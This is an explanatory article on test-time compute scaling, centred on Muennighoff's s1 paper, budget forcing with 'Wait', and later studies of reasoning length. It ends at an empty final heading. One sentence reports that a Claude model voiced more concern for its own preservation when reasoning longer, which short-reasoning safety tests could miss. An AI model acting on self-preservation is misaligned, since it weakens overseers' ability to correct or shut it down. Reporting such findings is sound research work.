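# Niklas Muennighoff on test-time compute as a new scaling axis

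## Test-time compute and what Muennighoff has said about it

Test-time compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses to answer a query. For years, developers improved large language models mainly by scaling up training, with larger models, more text and more chips. Since 2024, many researchers have also tried to improve models' answers by scaling up test-time compute. Niklas Muennighoff, a computer science PhD student at Stanford, is a lead author of one of the best-known open papers on this approach.

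### What it costs to train a model and to use it

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the real one slightly more probable. Shorter stages usually follow, on worked examples or on tasks with a reward for success. After that the parameters stay fixed. When a user asks something, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, one token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

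Researchers count the work in FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). Two approximations, which Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues popularized in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), cover most purposes:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad C_{\text{test}} \approx 2NT$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $T$ the number of tokens in the answer. The 2 is there because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute because it traces the error both to the parameters and to the intermediate values from earlier layers. Training therefore takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

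Qwen2.5-32B, the Alibaba model that Muennighoff and his colleagues later built on, has about 32 billion parameters. Alibaba reports training it on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating an answer of 8,000 tokens, including reasoning, takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The developer could therefore generate almost 7 billion such answers before using as much compute as training did. This ratio is $3D/T$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

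Both formulas are rough. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, and $N$ should count only those. For example, Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but 32 billion active ones, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), so generating a token with it takes about as much compute as with the far smaller Qwen model. The formulas also leave out the compute spent attending to earlier text, which is minor for a short answer but substantial at the tens of thousands of tokens that long reasoning reaches.

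A developer pays for training once, before anyone uses the model, whereas test-time compute adds a cost to every query. Whoever runs the model can choose to use ten times as much compute on a hard question as on an easy one without changing the parameters.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use more computation to answer a question in two basic ways. Sequential scaling extends a single line of reasoning, in which later steps build on earlier ones and can correct their mistakes. Parallel scaling makes several independent attempts, then chooses among them or combines them. One way to do this is majority voting, which selects the most common final answer.

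One answer of 8,000 tokens and four answers of 2,000 tokens use the same amount of compute by the formula above. The four can finish sooner because they can run in parallel, while the single answer has to generate all 8,000 tokens in sequence. The two approaches also fail differently. Suppose a problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. If a single attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is right 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If a single attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, so it doesn't help on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake.

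OpenAI brought all this to wide attention in September 2024 with o1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before its final answer. (The pieces of text in that reasoning are called thinking tokens.) OpenAI reported that accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising with test-time compute. Its figures mixed the two methods: o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with one attempt each, and 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, summarizing a podcast with the o1 researchers, called this a new dimension for improving AI and suggested that the ceiling on performance might be higher than people had thought. So people were already discussing a second axis before Muennighoff wrote about it. OpenAI did not disclose its method, and many attempts to reproduce it followed. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang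 and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest approach that would work.

### Muennighoff's career and present affiliation

Niklas Muennighoff's profile at Knight-Hennessy Scholars, the Stanford scholarship program he joined in 2025, summarizes his background. He comes from Munich and earned a bachelor's degree in business administration at Peking University. He led the creation of MTEB, a widely used software package for evaluating AI models, and then led 23 researchers at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in building OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model.

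Much of his earlier research concerned training compute. The most relevant paper is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues studied what a developer should do when fresh text runs short. They found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text. With more repetition, each extra pass helps less, and eventually additional compute adds nothing.

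That result is one reason to look for gains somewhere other than pretraining. Muennighoff and his colleagues motivate s1 by o1 and the secrecy around it, though, so the paper is not simply a follow-up to that result. They trained the Qwen model further on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning and controlled how long it reasoned with a method they call budget forcing, which raised its score on the 2024 examination from 50% to 57%. The paper has ten authors, four of them marked as equal contributors, and Muennighoff's affiliations at the time were Stanford, the Allen Institute and the company Contextual AI. It appeared in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

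By March 2026 he was also working at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists him among the 54 members of the research team behind the company's coding model. In August, Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* that SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of the company. It is unclear whether Muennighoff stayed on after the sale.

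### The position in the s1 paper

Muennighoff and colleagues describe test-time scaling as a "new scaling paradigm" built on top of pretrained models. On this view, training compute supplies the ability, and test-time compute gets more out of it. For example, s1 starts from a model that Alibaba had already trained with some 10²⁴ FLOP. Muennighoff also continued to work on pretraining after s1. His publication list, dblp's *Niklas Muennighoff*, includes papers from before s1 on scaling laws for numerical precision and vocabulary size, and one from October 2025 on multilingual pretraining, alongside several later papers on reasoning.

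The authors focus on sequential rather than parallel scaling because they believe that it "should scale better", since later computations can use intermediate results. They offer this as an intuition, and it is reasonable. If step ten of a proof needs the result of step nine, a long chain already has that result, while every independent attempt has to derive it again. A model can also catch its own mistakes during a long chain, which a vote among short attempts doesn't allow.

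However, a chain can carry an error forward as easily as a correct result. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out in its report on s1 that a model may reach the right answer and then change it in later steps, and presented the ability to cut reasoning off as a remedy. Sequential scaling should therefore work better than several short attempts if the extra steps are mostly useful checking. If the model mostly second-guesses itself, the extra tokens are wasted or even harmful, and several short attempts might work better.

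On the project page, Muennighoff and colleagues report that budget forcing scales better than majority voting. They also note that a single line of reasoning eventually outgrows the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. To scale past that limit, they combine budget forcing with parallel methods.

The Cursor team later dealt with the same limit in another way. During training, Composer 2 summarizes its own work when the text gets long and carries on from the summary, and the reward for the final result also reaches the summaries, so that training favors the ones that preserved what mattered. In effect this lets one line of work run past the context window without any switch to parallel attempts. The team also built the choice of how much to spend into training, where s1 had imposed it from outside. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with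 the length of the work:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The quantity $x$ combines thinking tokens, tool use and the number of turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The slope is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, so when $k$ and $q$ are positive, each extra unit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, an extra unit at $x = 99$ adds a tenth as much as it would at $x = 0$. The penalty therefore strongly discourages extra effort on easy requests but only weakly on hard ones.

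During the Cursor team's reinforcement learning (training by reward), the average score of a single attempt and the score of the best of several both rose, so parallel attempts were still useful. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model settle on solutions it could already find, which would leave little to gain from sampling it repeatedly. The Cursor result suggests otherwise, but it comes from one team and covers only coding tasks. The team's report doesn't say who did what, so it is evidence about the work Muennighoff has joined and only weak evidence about his own opinions.

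### Talks, press remarks and forecasting

Muennighoff has spoken about test-time scaling at least three times. He was the guest on TWIML's *Inside s1* (2025), a podcast episode from March 3 of that year. Its description lists the topics as parallel and sequential scaling, how s1 compares with o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) versus reinforcement learning, but it doesn't include his answers. He also gave a Microsoft GenAI talk on s1 that month, and there is a video of it. The third was *Test-time scaling* (2025), an invited talk at a workshop on efficient reasoning at the NeurIPS conference. The program gives its title but no abstract. Titles and topic lists don't show what he argued, so this account of his position relies on the jointly written paper and project page.

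The press quoted Muennighoff mostly on cost. According to the TechCrunch story reprinted in Kowatek's *Researchers created an open rival to OpenAI's o1 'reasoning' model*, he said he could rent the necessary compute for about $20. SiliconANGLE reported this as the cost of the hardware needed to develop the model, which is a much larger claim. Mauran's *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1* put the figure at under $50 and reported that Muennighoff had explained by email that it was an estimate based on the running time and the number of chips.

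The arithmetic supports the narrow reading. The training run took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, so $20 implies a rent of just under $3 per chip-hour. That covers one run of supervised fine-tuning, but not the pretraining of the Qwen model, the Google model that generated the example reasoning, or any earlier experiments. At the H100's peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run used at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Alibaba had used to pretrain Qwen. The $20 figure shows how cheaply a team can add long reasoning to a strong existing model, but it is no guide to the cost of building one from scratch.

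The sources contain very little from Muennighoff on forecasting or regulation. Neither the project page nor the press reports include a remark by him on how test-time compute should change predictions of AI progress, or on laws that attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a set threshold. The impact statement in the s1 paper doesn't discuss either subject. His scholarship profile mentions a hope of contributing to artificial general intelligence that can one day help cure diseases, but gives no date. The title closest to regulation in the dblp list is a 2024 paper on Aurora-M, a multilingual model that the paper's 45 authors, including Muennighoff, red-teamed (deliberately probed for harmful output) in line with a US executive order. That work concerns how a model behaves under testing and doesn't commit him to a view on whether there should be a compute threshold or where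 it should be set.

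## The controlled experiments in the s1 paper

Muennighoff has said little individually about test-time compute, so his case for it rests mostly on what he and his nine co-authors measured. In early 2025 they fine-tuned one model, varied how long it reasoned and scored it on three benchmarks. The scores show how extra reasoning affected that model, but they don't indicate what current models can do.

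### How the team chose 1,000 questions

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a public collection of mathematics problems. The rest included olympiad questions in several sciences and problems from standardized tests such as the LSAT. The team added 182 questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in probability and 23 hard brain teasers like those trading firms use in interviews. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model generated a written line of reasoning (a trace) and an answer for each question. The team removed questions that overlapped with the benchmarks.

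They then filtered for quality, difficulty and diversity. They first dropped the questions where the request to Gemini had failed, which left 54,116, and then those with formatting problems, such as references to missing images, which left 51,581. To judge difficulty, they gave each question to two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and dropped every question that either model solved. That left 24,496. For diversity, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by subject. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring those with longer traces. The final set, s1K, has 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, including 384 that the team exempted from the later filters because they came from sources it already trusted.

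Only 53.6% of the answers in s1K are correct. The team kept the wrong ones because it wanted examples of reasoning more than correct answers. Zitong Yang, another lead author, argues in his dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), that if 1,000 examples, about half of them wrong, are enough to produce strong reasoning, then the ability must already have been present after pretraining, and fine-tuning only brought it out. This seems broadly right to the extent that 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics. But the team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained further after pretraining, so the experiment can't show how much of the ability came from pretraining alone. An example with a wrong final answer can also contain many correct steps.

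The 26-minute fine-tuning run produced the model s1-32B. To test whether the careful selection of questions mattered, the team repeated the training with other sets of questions. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, measured without forcing the models to reason longer. AIME24 is the 2024 mathematics examination, with 30 problems; MATH500 has 500 competition problems; and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

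| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for diversity | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the full dataset took 394 chip-hours, against 7 for s1K, and brought no clear benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on AIME24 runs from 13 points worse than s1K to 20 points better, a wide range because the test has only 30 problems. The random and diversity-only sets did worse than s1K by more than chance would easily explain. The interval for the set with the longest traces just reaches zero, and that set did best on GPQA Diamond, so the evidence for combining all three criteria is weaker than the AIME24 scores alone suggest.

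### Budget forcing step by step

After fine-tuning, s1-32B writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. Budget forcing is a small change to the program that runs the model, and it doesn't change the model's parameters.

To shorten the reasoning, the program counts thinking tokens. When the count reaches the limit, the program inserts the end marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks the end marker when the model is about to produce it, and can add the word "Wait" instead. The model then continues from "Wait", which in ordinary writing is often followed by a second look, so it is likely to re-examine its reasoning. The program can do this several times in a row.

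The paper illustrates this with the question of how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". The model goes through the letters, concludes there are 2 and is about to stop. The program blocks the end marker and adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts again and answers 3.

The program would also have added "Wait" after a correct count, so budget forcing helps only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it changes from right to wrong.

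### Three measures of a scaling method

Muennighoff and colleagues propose three measures for comparing methods of controlling test-time compute. Each method produces a set of runs $A$, where $a$ is the number of thinking tokens in a run and $f(a)$ is that run's accuracy.

Control is the share of runs in which the compute stays within the prescribed limits:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}(a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max})$$

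The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Scaling is the average slope over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|A|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{a,b \in A \\ b > a}} \frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

Performance is simply the highest accuracy in any run, $\max_{a \in A} f(a)$.

Suppose a model gets 20% right with 1,000 tokens, 30% with 2,000 and 40% with 4,000. Accuracy rises by 10 points per thousand tokens between the first and second runs, by 5 between the second and third, and by about 6.7 between the first and third (20 points over 3,000 tokens). The average of these three rates is about 7.2.

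That average doesn't show that the slope halved along the way. It also depends heavily on which budgets the researchers test. If they add a run with 8,000 tokens and the model still gets 40%, the average falls to about 4.4, which is well above zero even though the last 4,000 tokens didn't improve accuracy. A positive scaling score therefore means that more compute helped somewhere in the tested range, possibly only at the low end.

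### What longer reasoning added

The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME24 problems (26.7%) before fine-tuning. s1-32B solved 15 (50.0%) when it could stop by itself, and 17 (56.7%) with budget forcing, at an average of about 7,320 thinking tokens. The forced continuations therefore added two problems. Most of the improvement came with fine-tuning, which also taught the model to write long reasoning.

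A gain of two problems is weak evidence. Perhaps "Wait" fixed two answers and spoiled none, but if each change were equally likely to fix or spoil an answer, that would still happen one time in four. The other benchmarks add a little evidence, since budget forcing raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 56.6% to 59.6% (six questions) and on MATH500 from 92.6% to 93.0% (two questions). All three scores rose, but by a total of only ten questions out of 728.

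Muennighoff and colleagues also report that identical settings could give noticeably different scores, because tiny rounding differences on the chips sometimes change one token and then everything after it. They ran their final evaluations at full numerical precision to reduce this. Even so, the paper gives s1-32B without budget forcing 56.6% on GPQA Diamond in one place and 57.6% in another. That one-point difference is a third of the gain the paper credits to budget forcing on this benchmark.

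According to the abstract, s1-32B beats OpenAI's o1-preview by "up to 27%" on competition mathematics. That is a relative difference. On AIME24, s1-32B scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a gap of 12 percentage points. On MATH500, s1-32B led by 93.0% to 85.5%, but o1-preview was well ahead on GPQA Diamond, with 73.3%. Two other models did much better than s1-32B on AIME24: the full o1, and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, which scored 72.6%. s1-32B needed impressively little extra training, but even then it was not the best reasoning model of its size.

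Blocking the end marker twice gave 53.3% on AIME24. According to the model card that the team published as simplescaling, the 56.7% came from blocking it up to four times. By six times the curve had flattened, and blocking the marker too often made the model repeat itself in loops. The context window also limits how long the model can reason. Yang acknowledges both limits and notes that the team could show scaling over a wide range of accuracies partly because shortening the reasoning runs into neither of them. Much of the rise in the graphs comes from runs in which the program cut the model off early, and a model that has to answer halfway through a solution will naturally do badly. The claim that a developer can gain new ability from extra compute depends on the short part of the curve where the model reasons for longer than it would have by itself.

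The choice of word made some difference. When the end marker was blocked twice, adding "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME24, whereas "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word at all each left the score at 50.0%. Blocking the marker without adding a word lowered the scores on the other two benchmarks to 90.2% and 55.1%. "Hmm" matched "Wait" on those two. Some prompt to reconsider therefore seems useful, but "Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME24 problem.

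### Other ways to control the length

The team compared budget forcing with four alternatives on AIME24. Three put an instruction in the prompt: a maximum number of tokens, a maximum number of reasoning steps of about 100 tokens each, or a general request to think for a short or long time. The fourth, rejection sampling, generates answers repeatedly until one fits within a length limit.

| Method | Control | Scaling | Best AIME24 score |
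|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Request for short or long thinking | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

The paper gives no unit for the scaling column, so using only the signs and rough order of the values is safest. The general request has the steepest slope, but that slope comes from two runs, compared with five for each of the other methods.

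The model could not count its own tokens reliably, even after training on the task. When limited to fewer steps, it made each one longer, so the total number of tokens hardly changed. Adding budget forcing to either kind of limit raised control to 100% but didn't raise the best score. Budget forcing's higher accuracy is a more interesting result than its better control, which is almost guaranteed because a program that inserts the end marker at 4,000 tokens can't overshoot that limit.

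The strangest result came from rejection sampling, where accuracy fell as the length limit rose. The team sampled answers from s1-32B until every question had one below the limit, which ranged from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Every limit was tested on the same 30 questions, so easy questions having shorter answers can't explain the drop. The team examined one question that the model got right under a limit of 4,000 tokens and wrong under a limit of 8,000. In the short answer it took the correct approach immediately, while in the long one it kept backtracking. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a short trace often means the model was on the right track from the start, while a long one often means it made a mistake and was trying to recover.

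One example can't establish that, but the explanation is plausible and compatible with the gains from budget forcing. Students who spend longest on an exam question may often be the ones who started badly, but telling a student to check the answer can still help. The result does mean that nobody should judge the value of extra reasoning by how long a model happens to reason. Rejection sampling also takes a lot of compute to get good short answers. At the limit of 3,500 tokens, it took an average of 655 tries per question, and the length of the accepted answer doesn't include the tokens in the rejected attempts.

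### Does sequential scaling beat parallel scaling?

The paper's main evidence that sequential scaling works better is a comparison with majority voting. The team generated 64 answers per question and took the most common answer among 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64. Voting improved the score, but never to the level of s1-32B with budget forcing. Yang repeats the comparison in his dissertation and treats it as confirming the team's intuition.

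The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how compute is spent, because the voting used the original Qwen model and the sequential runs used s1-32B. Fine-tuning alone had raised the AIME24 score by 23 points, so voting started 23 points behind. The comparison is still useful because it shows that brief fine-tuning followed by long reasoning beat a large number of votes by the original model. A fair test would use s1-32B for both methods, spend the same number of tokens on forced continuations as on votes, and compare the scores.

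The closest thing to this in the paper favors parallel scaling. The team tried REBASE, which builds several solutions in parallel. After each step, a separate reward model scores the partial solutions, and the higher-scoring ones get more continuations. A majority vote then picks the final answer. With 16 solutions per question, REBASE did better than both plain majority voting and sequential scaling.

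This result also has several limitations. The team used an older model that it had trained to follow step limits, and the sequential runs relied on those limits instead of "Wait". When the limit was 512 steps, 12 of the 30 answers overran the context window, which greatly lowered the sequential score. The token counts for REBASE also leave out the reward model, which has about 34 billion parameters. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, reading the solutions would take about as much compute as writing them. REBASE is also only partly parallel, since later steps build on earlier ones that the reward model selected.

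Yang offers a cleaner comparison from a different setting. He had GPT-5 propose ways to speed up the training of a small language model, and a program ran each proposal as an experiment. In one arm GPT-5 saw the results of earlier rounds before proposing more, while in the other it made each proposal independently. The arms started out about equal, and the one with feedback pulled ahead from the next round on. Both arms used the same model and the same number of proposals, so the advantage does come from building on earlier work. But each round brought in new information from real experiments, whereas a model that reads "Wait" has to find its mistake without any.

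The s1 experiments therefore leave the question open. Later work has tested it more directly. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) favors parallel attempts, while *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a way for sequential methods to outperform them.

### Better traces in s1.1

Soon after the first release, the team trained the model again on the same 1,000 questions, using traces from DeepSeek's R1 instead of Gemini. The simplescaling card compares the new model, s1.1-32B, with the old one, using budget forcing for both. They tied at 56.7% on AIME24. On the first 2025 AIME exam, which has 15 problems, the score rose from 26.7% to 60.0%, or from 4 problems to 9. The gains were smaller on MATH500, from 93.0% to 95.4%, and on GPQA Diamond, from 59.6% to 63.6%.

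The 2025 result is a large jump on a small test, and it came from changing the training examples while keeping the same method for extending the reasoning. On AIME24, s1.1 reached 56.7% when it stopped by itself, and adding "Wait" brought no further gain. One possible explanation is that R1's traces already contain a lot of checking and backtracking, so a model trained on them does both without the "Wait" that prompted s1 to do so.

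## Later experiments on whether longer reasoning raises accuracy

Since the s1 paper appeared, other researchers have tried "Wait" on more models, extended reasoning much further, and compared longer reasoning with voting. Most used the same few mathematics benchmarks and open models from 2024 and 2025.

### Re-tests of budget forcing

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested the three components of s1 separately: fine-tuning on reasoning traces, cutting reasoning off, and adding "Wait". The tests used AIME24 and five models: s1-32B, DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen2.5 models without training on long traces, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

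Wu first cut the models off at various token limits, leaving out the R1-distilled model because it kept reasoning when told to answer. Accuracy rose with the limit in all four remaining models, including the Qwen model that s1 started from, which never got much above 12%. Accuracy can therefore rise with the limit without s1's fine-tuning or much reasoning ability. Some problems need longer solutions than others, so each lower limit forces the model to guess on a few more of them.

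The results for "Wait" were much less regular. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs (two for DeepSeek-V3) and how often the first "Wait" left the answer unchanged.

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

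The best model changed one answer in 90 attempts, and the others gained at most one problem per run. Using the team's published outputs, Wu found that s1-32B kept changing its answers to two problems during the first four "Waits". After that, all the changes in its score came from one problem.

These numbers are tiny, and no model in the table got worse. Wu's procedure also differed from s1's: for the four other models, Wu added "Wait" after the finished response, whereas s1 blocks the end marker before the model has committed to an answer. A model may be more likely to repeat an answer it has already presented as final. This difference doesn't affect the result about cutting reasoning short, which confirms that most of s1's curve reflects the accuracy a model loses when it has to stop early.

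In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried budget forcing on other model families, on models without reasoning training, and with words other than "wait". It helped in some cases but not in others. In translation, even a single forced "wait" consistently lowered quality, according to *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025).

Cutting reasoning off has been more reliably useful. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba reasoning model, a limit of about 4,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond. The model ran out of tokens in 96% of attempts. When the team inserted the end marker and asked for an answer, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points. The same step added 9 points on AIME problems. The method works well under a tight token limit, but it doesn't give the model any new ability.

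### When more reasoning lowers the score

Wu added only a few "Waits". In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended reasoning much further in three R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its usual 385 thinking tokens. Adding "Wait" raised its score to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but the score fell to 70.3% by about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME24.

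The team explains this shape by variance. In its simplified model, an answer is a random draw from a bell curve, and the reward is a second bell curve centered on the best answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the two centers and $V$ the sum of the two variances, which grows as the answers scatter. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{e^{-d^2/(2V)}}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $V$ to zero puts the maximum at $V = d^2$. If the model's typical answer is far from the best answer, some extra spread helps because a few answers land near the best one, but past the maximum, too many land far away. If the typical answer is already close, any extra spread hurts.

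Ghosal and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion produced by randomness.

The entropy figures make the fall in accuracy credible, since they show that the model's answers scatter. The claim about the early gains is weaker. The smallest model already answered 82% of the GSM8K problems correctly, so if "Wait" only scattered its answers, it would spoil many more answers than it corrected, and the score would drop immediately. The 5-point rise suggests that the model was correcting real mistakes at first, as Muennighoff and his co-authors had argued.

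### Long answers and wrong answers

In s1's rejection-sampling test, short answers were more often right, and later studies found the same pattern in other models. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* sampled five answers per question from several R1 models, from QwQ (an earlier Alibaba reasoning model) and from LIMO, which, like s1, was fine-tuned on a small set of examples. For every model and on all four benchmarks, correct answers were on average shorter than wrong answers to the same question. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took 100 samples per question and found the same for reasoning models, but no stable pattern for most general-purpose ones. Wrong answers also had a higher density of words such as "wait" and "however".

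None of this shows that length causes errors, since a model that has trouble with a question may both write more and make more mistakes. To test whether length is the cause, researchers have to change it themselves and keep the questions the same.

*Revisiting* forced models through 40 rounds of revision on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model got steadily worse. LIMO and the R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated. The share of answers that went from wrong to right stayed low, and when the two larger R1 models started with a wrong answer, they kept it about 70% of the time. Forced length therefore harmed the weaker models and mostly stopped helping the better ones after about ten rounds.

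In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to lower accuracy. One type of prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. To compare reasoning lengths, they asked for a given amount of reasoning in the controlled setup, and in the natural setup they sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length.

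With irrelevant probabilities in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural setup. Confusion could explain R1's result, because the long answers may come from attempts that went wrong early. It can't easily explain Claude Opus 4's drop in the controlled setup, where every reasoning budget covered the same questions. But even there, asking a model to think harder may suggest that the question is a puzzle, which would make the distractors look relevant.

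OpenAI's o3 did better with more reasoning when Gema and colleagues used code as the distractors and controlled the reasoning length, so the effect also depends on the model. They found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, where Ghosal and colleagues had seen a large one. Gema's team tested mostly much larger models and requested long reasoning instead of blocking the end marker, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The team also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, which a safety test that allows only short reasoning could miss.

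On hard questions, some models are more accurate in their longer traces. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. On easy questions, shorter traces were more accurate for all eight. On hard questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 45% in long traces and 22% in short ones, while R1's was 48% in long traces and 61% in short ones. They suggest that the reinforcement learning method used to train each model explains this difference, but they put R1 and a model fine-tuned on its traces in different groups because of a one-point difference (34% against 33%). The models also determined their own trace lengths, so these comparisons have the same confounding problem.

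Muennighoff also co-authored *Retro-Search* (2025), by Ximing Lu and colleagues, which presents a method for shortening reasoning traces. The method goes back through a finished trace to the points where the model abandoned one line of thought for another. It tries continuing the earlier line and keeps the result if it reaches the right answer in fewer steps. A 7-billion-parameter R1 model fine-tuned on its own revised traces produced 31% shorter reasoning and scored 7.7% higher across seven mathematics benchmarks. Much of the length in such traces is evidently unnecessary. This is compatible with s1's case for sequential scaling, because later steps don't build on abandoned lines of thought.

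### Reinforcement learning and the useful length of reasoning

The s1 experiments left open whether reinforcement learning lets a model make good use of longer reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B at six token limits on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt and no reward for unfinished attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

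| Token limit | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| After training with an 8k limit | 1.1 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

The effect that Wu described explains much of the original model's rise. The model ran out of tokens in two thirds of its attempts at the 16k limit, but in only 7% at 64k. Even so, useful reasoning can run much longer than it did in s1. At the highest limit, the model used about 27,000 tokens on average without any "Wait", nearly four times as many as s1-32B with budget forcing. It has an eighth of the parameters, so its test-time compute was about half of s1's by the rough formula of two operations per parameter per token. Its score was also much higher, although the two sets of problems only partly overlap and Alibaba trained it later.

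The second row shows that reinforcement learning can also shorten that range. The extra training raised accuracy by 41 points at the 8k limit but lowered it by 22 points at 64k. Using "Wait" to force a version trained with a 4k limit to continue up to four times didn't change its AIME score at 64k. The loss was smaller when the training problems were easy enough to finish within the limit. Supervised fine-tuning on traces that the team had cut short had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on naturally short traces did not. The loss therefore seems to come more from training on reasoning that the limit keeps cutting off than from reinforcement learning itself.

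The lost range mattered less on other tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the version trained with an 8k limit scored within a point of the original at the 64k limit, and its average answer fell from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000. Developers can therefore save a lot of test-time compute this way if their users' questions don't need long reasoning. But Qwen3.5-4B is a small open model, and its curve doesn't measure how much extra reasoning helps the strongest models of 2026.

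### Sequential and parallel scaling compared again

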